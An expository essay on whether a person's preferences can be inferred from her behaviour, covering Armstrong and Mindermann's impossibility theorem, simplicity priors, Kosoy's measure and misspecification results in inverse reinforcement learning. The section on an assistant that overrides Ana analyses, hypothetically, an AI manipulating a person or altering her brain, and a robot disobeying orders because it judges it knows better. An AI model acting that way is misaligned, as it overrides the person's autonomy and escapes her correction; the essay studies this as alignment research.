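Suppose Ana's friend has the doughnut seller stop frying for a week, and Ana buys fruit every day. This rules out the pair of planner and reward function in which she likes doughnuts best and chooses well whether or not she smells them. She may still like doughnuts best but need the smell to remind her to stop for one. Or she may like doughnuts only when she can smell them frying, in which case she chose well all along. The friend can discard any pair that predicts Ana would buy something other than fruit when there is no smell, but every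 reward function will still have a planner that fits her behaviour.

Even reading an agent's whole program may not be enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine that presses one button until somebody presses a switch, then presses a second button until somebody presses the switch again. Perhaps the machine wants to press the first button, and the switch forces it to press the second. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from being forced to press the first. Or perhaps the switch changes what it wants. All three descriptions fit the program.

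Some readers of the post disagreed. One argued that because he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich and not to stab himself, he could reject the reward functions on which he wanted to be stabbed. He thought plenty of other natural assumptions would narrow the possibilities further. Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject particular reward functions, for instance by assuming that people aren't always anti-rational. But he thought that a huge number of reward functions, many of them simpler than the right one, would remain after a few obvious assumptions, and that nobody had yet stated the assumptions precisely enough to make the inference work.

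The reader is surely right about the knife, but he relied on an assumption as well as an observation. A man who wants to be stabbed, and always does the opposite of what he wants, would also have made a sandwich. The theorem allows that people can work out what others want, as they do every day, but it shows that they must rely on something besides behaviour to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions used in this way normative.

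They also see their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". In their version, the reward is the "ought" and the behaviour is the "is". We can't infer the reward from the behaviour without assuming something about how the reward influences the behaviour.

The comparison is inexact because Hume was writing about moral conclusions, whereas Ana's liking for fruit is a fact about her, even if a hidden one. Inferring it from her purchases seems more like inferring the cause of a fever from a temperature chart that several illnesses could produce. A doctor can do a blood test, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for Ana. Even if we knew everything that happens in her brain when she smells frying food, we would still have to decide whether to call the effect a temptation or an appetite. Hume's point applies best to that decision, which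 depends partly on what we count as a mistake.

### An assistant that overrides Ana

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and rewards to describe manipulation. Some advertising systems push people into buying a product and then conclude that they like it. An assistant could do the same to Ana by piping the smell of frying doughnuts along her whole route. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret. The extra smell overrides Ana's preference if she prefers fruit, but it is a helpful reminder if she likes doughnuts and sometimes forgets to buy one.

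Armstrong gives a starker example in *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*. An AI can secretly inject a man with heroin, after which he will choose more heroin, or leave him alone, in which case he will choose a feast. Three pairs fit this behaviour:

| Account of the man | Reward if injected | Reward if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| He is always rational, and the injection changes what he wants | 1 | 1/2 |
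| The injection forces him to take heroin, which happens to be what he then wants | 1 | 1/2 |
| The injection forces him to take heroin, and he only ever wanted the feast | 0 | 1/2 |

An AI that accepted either of the first two accounts would inject him. We accept the last one without hesitation, but his behaviour gives us no reason to prefer it.

Choosing the right account doesn't remove the danger. Suppose the assistant is certain that Ana values fruit at 1 and doughnuts at 0, and that she gives in to temptation. Over ten mornings she gets 2. If the assistant altered her brain so that she always chose what she prefers, she would get 10, a gain of 8. The assistant would still operate if it were only 90% sure and thought she might instead have the opposite preference, because it would expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 from making her buy fruit every day and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 from leaving her alone.

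The assistant might interfere even if Ana chose perfectly. Suppose a doughnut is worth 0.505 to her and fruit 0.5. The assistant could turn her into someone who adores fruit. If it sees a 2% chance that her new tastes would be her true ones, with fruit worth 1, it expects 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51 a morning, slightly more than the 0.505 she gets now. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize makes up for a small probability. *Rationalising humans* points out that the case of the irrational person is more worrying because it doesn't depend on unlikely rewards.

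Armstrong and Mindermann describe their argument as the darker side of one for disobedient robots. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and does what it judges best for her will on average do better than an obedient one. In their simulations, the robot's advantage was eventually larger with less rational people, but took longer to appear. The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of how people choose and what they might care about. Milli and colleagues warn that with a wrong model the advantage can easily turn into a loss, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. Their robot can only decline an order, while the assistant in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument can change the person who gives it.

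The definition of overriding allows this. If the assistant does nothing, Ana gives in to temptation and is also left with a regret of 8, so by the same definition the assistant is overriding her preference for fruit. Armstrong suggests another test, which is whether the person would have behaved differently if she had wanted something else. An incompetent person would, but someone under complete control wouldn't. We have to know Ana's planner to apply this test, and we can't infer her planner from her behaviour either.

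Most people would object to the operation because they value their identity and don't want anyone to coerce them. *Rationalising humans* raises this objection but says it is hard to express as a reward. The obvious way is to subtract a penalty from Ana's total if the assistant alters her. When the assistant is certain that she prefers fruit, any penalty above 8 would stop it. But the assistant would have to learn the size of the penalty from Ana's behaviour, which is compatible with a penalty of 80, a penalty of 1, or a reward for having the operation.

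## Does choosing the simplest explanation pick out the right preferences?

Many of the accounts that fit Ana's behaviour seem contrived, and scientists often reject a contrived hypothesis even when it fits their data. Suppose Ana has kept to her ten-morning cycle for a year. Her purchases fit the hypothesis that she will switch to fruit for good next Tuesday just as well as the hypothesis that she will carry on. An observer who gave equal credence to every possible future would have learned nothing about next week. Computer scientists call results of this kind No Free Lunch theorems. The usual solution is a simplicity prior, which gives more credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions and so favours the unbroken cycle.

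Armstrong and Mindermann think a simplicity prior won't let an observer work out what Ana wants. They proved part of this claim and left the rest as a conjecture.

### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of it. Listing Ana's purchases on 1,000 mornings takes 1,000 bits, one for each choice between two snacks. But a short program can print the same list from the rule that Ana buys fruit on mornings 4, 9, 14 and so on, and a doughnut on the rest. Dennett's test for real patterns relies on the same kind of compression.

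A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis with complexity K a weight of 2^−K, as Orseau's group recommended. If one hypothesis is ten bits longer than another, its prior probability is about a thousand times lower.

The complexity of a hypothesis depends on the programming language used to describe it. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 means "Ana prefers fruit but gives in to the smell of frying". A hypothesis's complexity in one language can exceed its complexity in another by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but there is no limit on how long that program can be. When hypotheses make different predictions, the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, because enough evidence will outweigh any fixed initial advantage. But the planner-reward pairs compatible with Ana's policy all predict the same purchases, so observing what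 she buys never changes the relative odds that the language initially gives them.

It is also unclear why simpler hypotheses should be more likely to be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for this belief. It quotes Sterkenburg, who defends Occam's razor by arguing from statistical learning theory that preferring simple hypotheses helps us make predictions that hold up on new data, whether or not the truth is simple. This is a good reason to prefer a simple account of what Ana will buy, but it gives no reason to prefer one of two accounts that predict the same purchases.

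### Six basic operations

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that anyone who can describe a sensible account of Ana can describe the degenerate ones with little extra effort. They use six operations:

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A planner p | The pair (p, 0), with every reward set to 0 |
| f₂ | A reward function R | The pair of the greedy planner and R |
| f₃ | A pair (p, R) | The policy p(R) |
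| f₄ | A pair (p, R) | The pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | A policy π | The planner that outputs π whatever the rewards are |
| f₆ | A policy π | The reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else |

Suppose we start with the account on which Ana prefers fruit but gives in to temptation. Applying f₃ gives us her purchases. To get the indifferent pair, we apply f₅, which turns the purchases into a planner that would make them whatever she wanted, and f₁, which adds a reward function on which she wants nothing. If we apply f₆ and f₂ to her purchases instead, we get the greedy pair, and f₄ turns that into the negated greedy pair.

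Each operation should take only a short program in any normal language. For example, the greedy planner in f₂ needs a loop over the available actions and a comparison with the best one so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning any pair into one of these three degenerate pairs, or into its own negation, adds at most c bits to its complexity. Unless c is large, this excludes the language in which 0 stands for the temptation account, because every other account would be extremely long in that language.

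### What the propositions prove

Proposition 7 is that, in a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the agent's policy. To prove it, let (p, R) be that simplest pair. We can turn it into the indifferent pair at a cost of at most c bits, so

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The same argument works for the other two. If the simplest account of Ana takes 10,000 bits and c is 20, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,020 bits.

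Under a simplicity prior, a difference of 20 bits corresponds to odds of about a million to one, even when the explanations being compared are 10,000 bits long. So the proposition doesn't show that the prior would favour a degenerate pair, or even make one reasonably likely. Armstrong and Mindermann don't give a value for the constant c, and say only that it should feel intuitively low enough. A reviewer of their 2018 NeurIPS submission pointed out that the constant in that version could be large and asked for an upper limit on it.

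Proposition 8 is that a pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits. This is because negating either pair gives the other and adds at most c bits.

In practice the difference may be much smaller than c. "Ana values fruit at 1 and doughnuts at 0, and picks the snack with the higher value" has the same number of words as "Ana values fruit at 0 and doughnuts at 1, and picks the snack with the lower value". A language with a shorter word for "higher" than for "lower" would make the first description shorter, whichever snack Ana actually prefers.

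### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Neither proposition shows how complex a reasonable pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "reasonable" if it matches human judgements about when people are being rational. They conjecture (Conjecture 9) that any reasonable pair for a human policy is much more complex than the simplest pair. If so, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs.

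They argue that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail. For example, Ariely and colleagues found that irrelevant digits influence what people will pay. The pair has to include this effect and specify how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects each person.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail can't be found in the policy. They cite Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard axiom of decision theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a pair contains information about both the person it describes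 and whoever drew it up, including the latter's culture and how the question was put to them.

Their last argument is that people have tried for thousands of years to separate rationality from preference, and nobody has found a simple method. They say this suggests, but does not prove, that no simple method exists.

### Counting running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. This might seem to favour the greedy pair unfairly, because the greedy planner has to check every snack to find the one with the highest reward, and each check involves working out what Ana would buy. With two snacks it does this twice. For a chess player with thirty legal moves, it would have to work out the player's move thirty times.

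Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalise slow programs:

Kt = length of the planner's program + length of the reward's program + log(running time)

KT = length of the planner's program + length of the reward's program + running time

Neither Kt nor KT rules out the indifferent pair, which only has to run the policy once. Under Kt, the greedy pair isn't much worse, because doubling the running time adds one bit and multiplying it by thirty adds about five. Under KT, the extra time could add much more. But a planner that can read the reward function's program can detect that the rewards were copied from a policy and run that policy directly, once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy pair and its negation then stay close to the minimum under both measures.

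Limiting the complexity of the planner alone wouldn't help either, because the greedy planner is very simple. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would favour the indifferent pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex wouldn't rule out degenerate pairs, because a new one could split the policy between the two parts by treating Ana as indifferent on odd mornings and greedy on even ones.

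### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that the same argument would imply that simplicity can't help physicists find the true laws of nature, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws L with initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E, where E is everything that happens. This also allows degenerate explanations, such as empty initial conditions with a single law that E happens, or initial conditions that are E itself with laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of E. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists haven't found a complete set after centuries of looking.

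Kokotajlo also thought the propositions left room for the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, his name for the idea that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Suppose the shortest description of Ana's purchases is that she prefers fruit but gives in when she smells frying. The indifferent pair then becomes "Ana wants nothing, and buys whatever someone who preferred fruit but gave in to the smell of frying would buy". That description contains the sensible one, so it is longer. All three degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so if the hypothesis is true, a search for the shortest pair should find the sensible one first.

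He thought the arguments for Conjecture 9 didn't count against this possibility. A sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. A description also doesn't have to be longer because it contains extra information. For example, "twenty nines" is shorter than the twenty digits written out, even though it also contains information about English spelling.

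Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, agreed with part of the comparison with physics. He thought that if physicists chose laws and initial conditions only by their length and their fit to events, they probably couldn't work out what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if the only law is that event E happens, then E would have happened even if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. But Shah expected physics to work by simple laws that stay the same when the initial conditions change. He would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads drove their behaviour in a similar way.

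Shah also argued that a great many pairs must be about as complex as the right one, so the chance that the right one is the simplest is close to zero. Kokotajlo answered that pairs of about the same complexity can still differ slightly. Adding a pointless twist to any theory gives another of nearly the same length, but a search for the shortest theory won't choose the longer one. Shah's argument works only if the right pair has no special connection to the shortest program, which is the point in dispute.

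### Armstrong's bias function

Armstrong accepted that there is much stronger formal support for the claim that the degenerate pairs are simple than for the claim that the sensible pair is complex. But he didn't accept the comparison with physics. Physicists want to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run, and with unlimited data and computing power they could complete that task. But an observer who could predict everything Ana would do in any circumstances would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes.

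He then gave a new argument for the conjecture. From any pair we can work out a bias function, which records how far the agent falls short of what it wants in each situation. This function is constant for each degenerate pair but very complicated for a sensible one, because people make different mistakes in different situations.

Armstrong compared the pairs to two zipped files. One unzips to a picture and a blank page, and the other to the same picture and a second, detailed one. The second file must be larger unless we can easily work out the detailed picture from the shared one. The shared picture stands for the policy and the detailed one for the bias function, so the sensible pair should be longer than a degenerate one.

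Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already contains the sensible pair, we can get the bias function from it by adding very little code, so the files will be about the same size. Armstrong agreed that a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy might exist, but he took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it.

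People have long failed to find the sensible pair, but this is weak evidence that the pair is complex, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how hard something is to find. A method can be simple to state and impossible to carry out. "Run every program of the right length until one of them prints this policy" is a short instruction, and if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, following it would lead to the sensible pair. But no one has a complete record of any person's policy or a computer that could do the search.

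Kokotajlo didn't claim that his hypothesis was true. He suspected that length alone was the wrong measure, since a short program might simulate a whole universe in which someone happened to write out a person's policy. He thought a prior that also counted running time might do better. He also expected that the best theory of the brain wouldn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, so people would still have to debate which parts an assistant should respect and which it should improve on. Both sides therefore doubted that simplicity was enough, and disagreed mainly about whether Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that it wasn't.

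### Prediction and satisfaction

A different objection, from a reader called Veedrac, is that even if Proposition 8 shows that (p, R) and (−p, −R) are about equally simple as formulas, it doesn't show this about physical people. A brain that competently pursues good outcomes might be simpler than one that incompetently pursues bad ones.

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that we attribute preferences to an agent by taking a stance towards it, not by discovering a fact about the world. What makes a stance good depends on our purpose. Dennett takes the intentional stance to predict what something will do. Armstrong proposes a preference stance to find out what would satisfy an agent's preferences. This stance treats the agent as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally.

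A stance can serve one purpose well and another badly. Armstrong draws an analogy from physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, comparing general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but someone who only wants to predict the orbit of Mercury could use either theory. One reader pointed out that the difference would matter to anyone who cared about angels.

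A helper who is inferring preferences is always in the position of the person who cares about angels, because accounts that predict the same behaviour can require opposite kinds of help, as Ana's friend found.

People seldom notice that predicting others and working out what they want are two purposes because, as Armstrong explains, they use the same mental machinery for both. We predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place, and this also gives us an idea of what they want. He thinks our goals and our ways of predicting one another evolved together, so the accounts that feel natural also predict fairly well. But an observer without this machinery would have to describe it in full. Similarly, "Thor is angry" may seem a simpler explanation of thunder than electromagnetism, but only to someone who already knows what anger is.

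This is the same problem as the choice of programming language. A person's capacity for empathy works like a language in which sensible accounts of other people are short. We may therefore be right to find the temptation account simpler than its negation, but it needn't be simpler for an observer without our empathy.

Armstrong's reply is less convincing as an answer to Veedrac, who was asking about mechanisms. A thermostat that calculated which setting would make the room most uncomfortable and then did the reverse would have more parts than an ordinary thermostat, and an engineer who opened it could find them. So simplicity may give us a reason to expect the ordinary mechanism. But we can also describe the ordinary thermostat, with no extra parts, as wanting a cold room and always failing to get one. Veedrac's objection applies only to the extra machinery, so it doesn't count against this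 second description. This leaves open whether examining the inside of an agent could show which description is right.

### Kosoy's measure

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), argues against Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour can reveal what an agent wants. She proposes to look for a utility function that is simple and that the agent satisfies unusually well. In one version, if we already know what the agent believes about its surroundings, the score of a utility function U is

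score(U) = log₂(1/P) − K(U)

where P is the probability that a policy chosen at random would do at least as well by U as the agent does. An agent gets a high score for U if few policies do as well and U is short to describe. Kosoy slightly prefers a related version, which replaces the first term with the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well. *PreDCA*, an explanation of her plan for an AI that would infer its users' values this way, makes the probability of U proportional to 2 to the power of this score.

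To try this on Ana's 1,000 mornings, suppose first that a random policy chooses between the two stalls by tossing a coin each day. The chance that it buys at least 800 doughnuts is about 2⁻²⁸³, so the first term for doughnuts is 283. Nearly every such policy buys at least 200 pieces of fruit, so the first term for fruit is almost 0.

The table's second column gives the first term for coin-tossing policies. The last column gives a very rough value for the whole score, assuming that random policies are more likely to have short programs than long ones.

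| What Ana might want | log₂(1/P) with coin-tossing policies | Score with a simplicity prior over policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (indifferent pair) | 0 | About 0 |
| Today's snack (greedy pair) | 1,000 | About 0 |
| Anything but today's snack (negated greedy pair) | 0 | Minus the complexity of her policy |
| Doughnuts | 283 | About 0 |
| Fruit | Almost 0 | A little below 0 |

With coin-tossing policies, the greedy pair easily scores best. Only one sequence of purchases in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gets today's snack every time, and describing Ana's cycle takes far fewer than 700 extra bits. Readers of *PreDCA* noticed the same problem and worked out that such a measure could imply that a man's only goal is to act exactly like a copy of his own brain.

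Kosoy avoids this by using a simplicity prior over policies. If Ana's policy takes k bits to describe, a policy drawn from this prior matches it with probability about 2^−k, so the first term is about k. A reward for following her policy also takes about k bits to describe, so the two terms cancel. The negated greedy pair scores even lower. Every policy does at least as well as Ana at avoiding today's snack, so the first term is zero and nothing offsets the description length.

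But doughnuts now score about 0 as well. "Always buy a doughnut" is a very short program, and it gets more doughnuts than Ana does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that a policy's score can't be much higher than its complexity, so we can learn little from the measure about anyone who behaves as simply as Ana. It should work better for a complicated agent with a goal that is short to state, such as a program that plays chess to win. Even in chess, though, a short program that searched every possible continuation would play perfectly if it had enough time. When a reader raised this difficulty, Kosoy answered that she regards the present version as a toy model and that a realistic one would count computation.

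The measure also rules out the negated greedy pair because it includes the assumption that agents tend to do well at what they want. If Ana really prefers fruit but gives in to temptation, we cannot use the measure to infer this from her purchases, and the coin-tossing version would assign a probability close to 1 to her preferring doughnuts. Kosoy thinks that most irrationality is better understood as noise or a lack of information or computing power, since people often change their behaviour when they learn about their irrationality. That may be true of bad arithmetic, but many people still give in to temptation even when they understand it well.

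One reader of *PreDCA* described how the measure could assign the wrong goal to people in general. Suppose one utility function counts certain chemical states in the brain, and another describes the happiness that people would want if they were much wiser. Human behaviour might satisfy both about equally well. The first is probably simpler, so the measure would rank it higher, and an AI might try to satisfy us by keeping our brains in vats.

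Kosoy had conjectured that a perfectly optimal agent's utility function is unique, apart from local changes of scale. She accepted a reader's counterexample, in which the utility function changes only after an action the agent never takes, but thinks another version may be true. She also expects that an observer could infer the utility function more or less perfectly only as the agent approached perfection, when it would no longer need help. She warns that for an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever a more capable helper could add.

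### How strong is each step?

Proposition 7 is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of a c-reasonable language and proves less than Armstrong and Mindermann need. As Kokotajlo points out, it is consistent with the sensible pair being the simplest. A degenerate pair that is c bits longer than the sensible one might have prior odds of a million to one against it.

Proposition 8 is a more serious objection because it applies even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. A small change in the language can reverse which of a pair and its negation is simpler, so we can't treat their difference in simplicity as evidence. The same is true of a physical theory and a version with two cancelling minus signs, but a physicist can use either one. A helper who chooses the wrong sign will bring Ana the snack she dislikes.

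That problem is easy to fix by assuming that people usually act to get what they want. Armstrong said that two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but he thought that excluding all the other bad pairs would amount to specifying the right one by hand.

Whether he is right depends on Conjecture 9, which remains unproved. The argument from history gives it little support, and the bias function supports it only if we already doubt that the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains a sensible account of their mistakes. Shah's reason for doubting this seems the best one. Brains probably don't work by applying a planner to a reward function, so we have no particular reason to expect the shortest description of what they do to take that form.

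The running-time results make it unlikely that a different general measure of simplicity would favour the sensible pair, though Armstrong and Mindermann only sketched the proof. A prior that counts running time might still favour that pair if brains turned out to contain something like a reward function.

Simplicity can still be useful once we have assumed something about how people choose. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Orseau's group, who classified the moving triangle as an agent, used a simplicity prior over goals together with a fixed rule for how agents make mistakes. With the rule fixed, the prior only had to choose between goals that predicted different paths. Kokotajlo's example is a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, and gives it where people will see. We could suppose that he does care and add a separate excuse for each failure, or that he wants to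 look generous. The second account is simpler, and many of us would believe it. But by the same reasoning we would conclude that Ana prefers doughnuts, when she may really prefer fruit and be tempted by the smell of frying. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* lists "we are always fully rational" among the simplest explanations of human behaviour, along with total irrationality and having no preferences at all. An observer who excludes the last two and then chooses the simplest account left will tend to explain people's mistakes as things they wanted.

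## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong kind of error?

Researchers inferring a reward function usually choose a model of the agent's errors in advance, most often noisy rationality. If the agent errs in some other way, the model is misspecified, meaning it doesn't match how the agent chooses.

Suppose Ana prefers fruit but gives in to temptation on eight mornings out of ten. A helper who assumes that she is noisily rational, with β = 1, compares two hypotheses: that a doughnut is worth 1 more to her than fruit, and that it is worth 1 less. She would buy a doughnut 73% of the time on the first hypothesis and 27% on the second. Each doughnut therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e, about 2.72, and each piece of fruit divides them by e. After ten mornings, the odds have changed by a factor of

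e⁸ / e² = e⁶ ≈ 400.

If the helper began undecided, he now favours the wrong answer by 400 to 1. After a hundred mornings the odds are about 10²⁶ to 1. Even if Ana had told him she preferred fruit, and he had started with million-to-one odds that this was true, her purchases would change his mind in less than a month.

The same calculation works well when the errors are random. If Ana preferred fruit by 1 and were noisily rational, she would buy it on 73% of mornings, and ten mornings would typically give odds of about 100 to 1 that she prefers fruit.

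The helper can't detect the problem by checking how well his model fits. If he lets the difference in value be any size, he will settle on 1.39 in favour of doughnuts, which predicts her 80% exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the point that any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen fits a version of noisy rationality. The method will therefore always produce a reward function, which may not be the agent's own.

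### Doing better than the person observed

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a helper with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The helper has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

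A helper with a perfectly accurate model of Ana could still only copy her, even though a more accurate model is a better one in most of machine learning. To improve on her choices, he needs to know which of them to discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's mistakes "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

He accepts that a simple model of error is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing their behaviour in full. He thinks the most likely principled answer to the question of what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what a helper is looking for.

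Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), explain how choosing a model for its predictive accuracy can favour the wrong reward function. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal, but makes small mistakes about how she pursues it, might predict only 98. An observer who chose the more accurate model would expect her to continue the boring task even when a short cut to the goal appeared.

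In that case, new circumstances would expose the error. They might not for Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he denies that smoking harms him. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. People can judge such cases from their experience of addiction, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn this insight into a formal assumption.

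### Procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish some tedious work and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work has a utility of -1 for her, and the observer has to infer how much she values having it done. A rational agent would do the work on the first day or never. After watching her put it off for six days, an observer who assumed noisy rationality was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, his estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because he now attributed her behaviour on all nine days to noise. Another observer, who allowed for the possibility that Alice was a hyperbolic discounter, never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

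A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number. This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and many behavioural scientists think it describes people better than a constant discount factor does. Discounting this way also leads people to change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to a woman at the front desk, so she joins. Once she is inside, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An observer who assumed a constant discount factor would have to conclude that she made a mistake, or that she likes having a membership she doesn't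 use.

Knowing that she discounts hyperbolically isn't always enough. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent's discounting isn't exponential, its behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for it. To see how this can happen, imagine two women who are noisily rational with β = 1 and correctly foresee how they will behave once they are inside the gym:

| | First woman | Second woman |
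|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | −0.55 |
| Exercising | −16 | −6 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 10 |
| Chance that she joins | 39% | 39% |
| Chance that she exercises once inside | 27% | 27% |
| Value, at the front desk, of joining and being sure to exercise | 1 | −0.22 |

The two women behave identically, but a trainer who made sure they exercised would be doing the first a favour, as she sees it at the front desk, and the second a disservice. Once inside, even the first woman would disagree that it was a favour, and Skalse and Abate point out that there is no longer a single sense in which one policy is better for her than another.

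### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

A wrong model of error can still lead to a useful answer. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an agent can depart from each of the standard models before an observer with unlimited data infers the wrong reward function. The inferred rewards pass their weaker test if they have the same best policies as the true rewards, and their stronger test if they rank all policies in the same order.

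| What the observer assumes | Right about the best policies if | Right about the whole ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses optimally | The assumption is exactly true | Not guaranteed even then |
| Noisy rationality | The agent's likeliest action in every state is its best one | Only the value of β is wrong |
| Noisy rationality, with the agent allowing for its own future noise | No simple condition | Only the assumed amount of noise is wrong |

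Suppose Ana likes fruit best, juice almost as much, and doughnuts far less. She buys fruit on half of her mornings, doughnuts on 30% and juice on 20%, because the juice bar is round the corner and she forgets about it. A helper who assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer that fruit is her favourite, since she buys it most often. But he will also infer that she prefers doughnuts to juice, so if the fruit stall closes, he will bring her a doughnut. With the Ana who gives in to temptation, he will get even her favourite wrong, because it isn't what she buys most often.

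These results assume that the observer knows the agent's discount factor and what its actions lead to. Skalse and Abate proved that any error about either can make the observer wrong about which policies are best. Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a small error can do a lot of harm, which they had not expected. They measured the error in the inferred rewards on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. This error can be as large as 0.5 however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. Small mistakes about the consequences of actions can cause an error just as large.

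The courier, for example, gets 3 for riding home, 0 for riding to the depot and 5 for delivering the parcel. His discount factor is 0.99, but the observer assumes it is 1. She might infer that riding to the depot is worth −400 to him and delivering the parcel 405. These add up to 5, which is more than 3, so they explain why he goes to the depot. But with his real discount factor, the route would be worth −400 + 0.99 × 405 = 0.95, which is less than 3, so anyone who used these rewards to plan his evening would send him home.

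This example depends on enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the observer assumed that no reward was larger than 10, the mistake about discounting could change the value of the route by at most 0.1. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results might not hold for an observer who can rule out enough reward functions in advance. The theorems therefore show that a nearly correct model isn't enough by itself, but they don't show that errors this large are common.

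### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a negative result. It applies to agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observations, they can construct an agent that differs from the observer's model as little as we like, but whose reward parameters the observer infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. They have to change the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded, and they think a mismatch like this is unlikely in practice.

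Their positive result is that, under certain assumptions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model.

The error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the agent's choices when given the true reward. The constant c is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. One assumption is that a unique reward function fits the data best. Another, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if Ana already prefers doughnuts, making them more rewarding never leads her to prefer fruit. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails.

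In Ana's case, the theorem allows a large error in the inferred reward because the model's error is large. Given her true preference, the noise model predicts that she buys doughnuts on 27% of mornings, but she buys them on 80%. The guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues bound the model error that results from a wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and an observer who uses 0.98 instead of 0.99, this bound is 400, while guessing uniformly among the four actions would give an error of at most 1.39.

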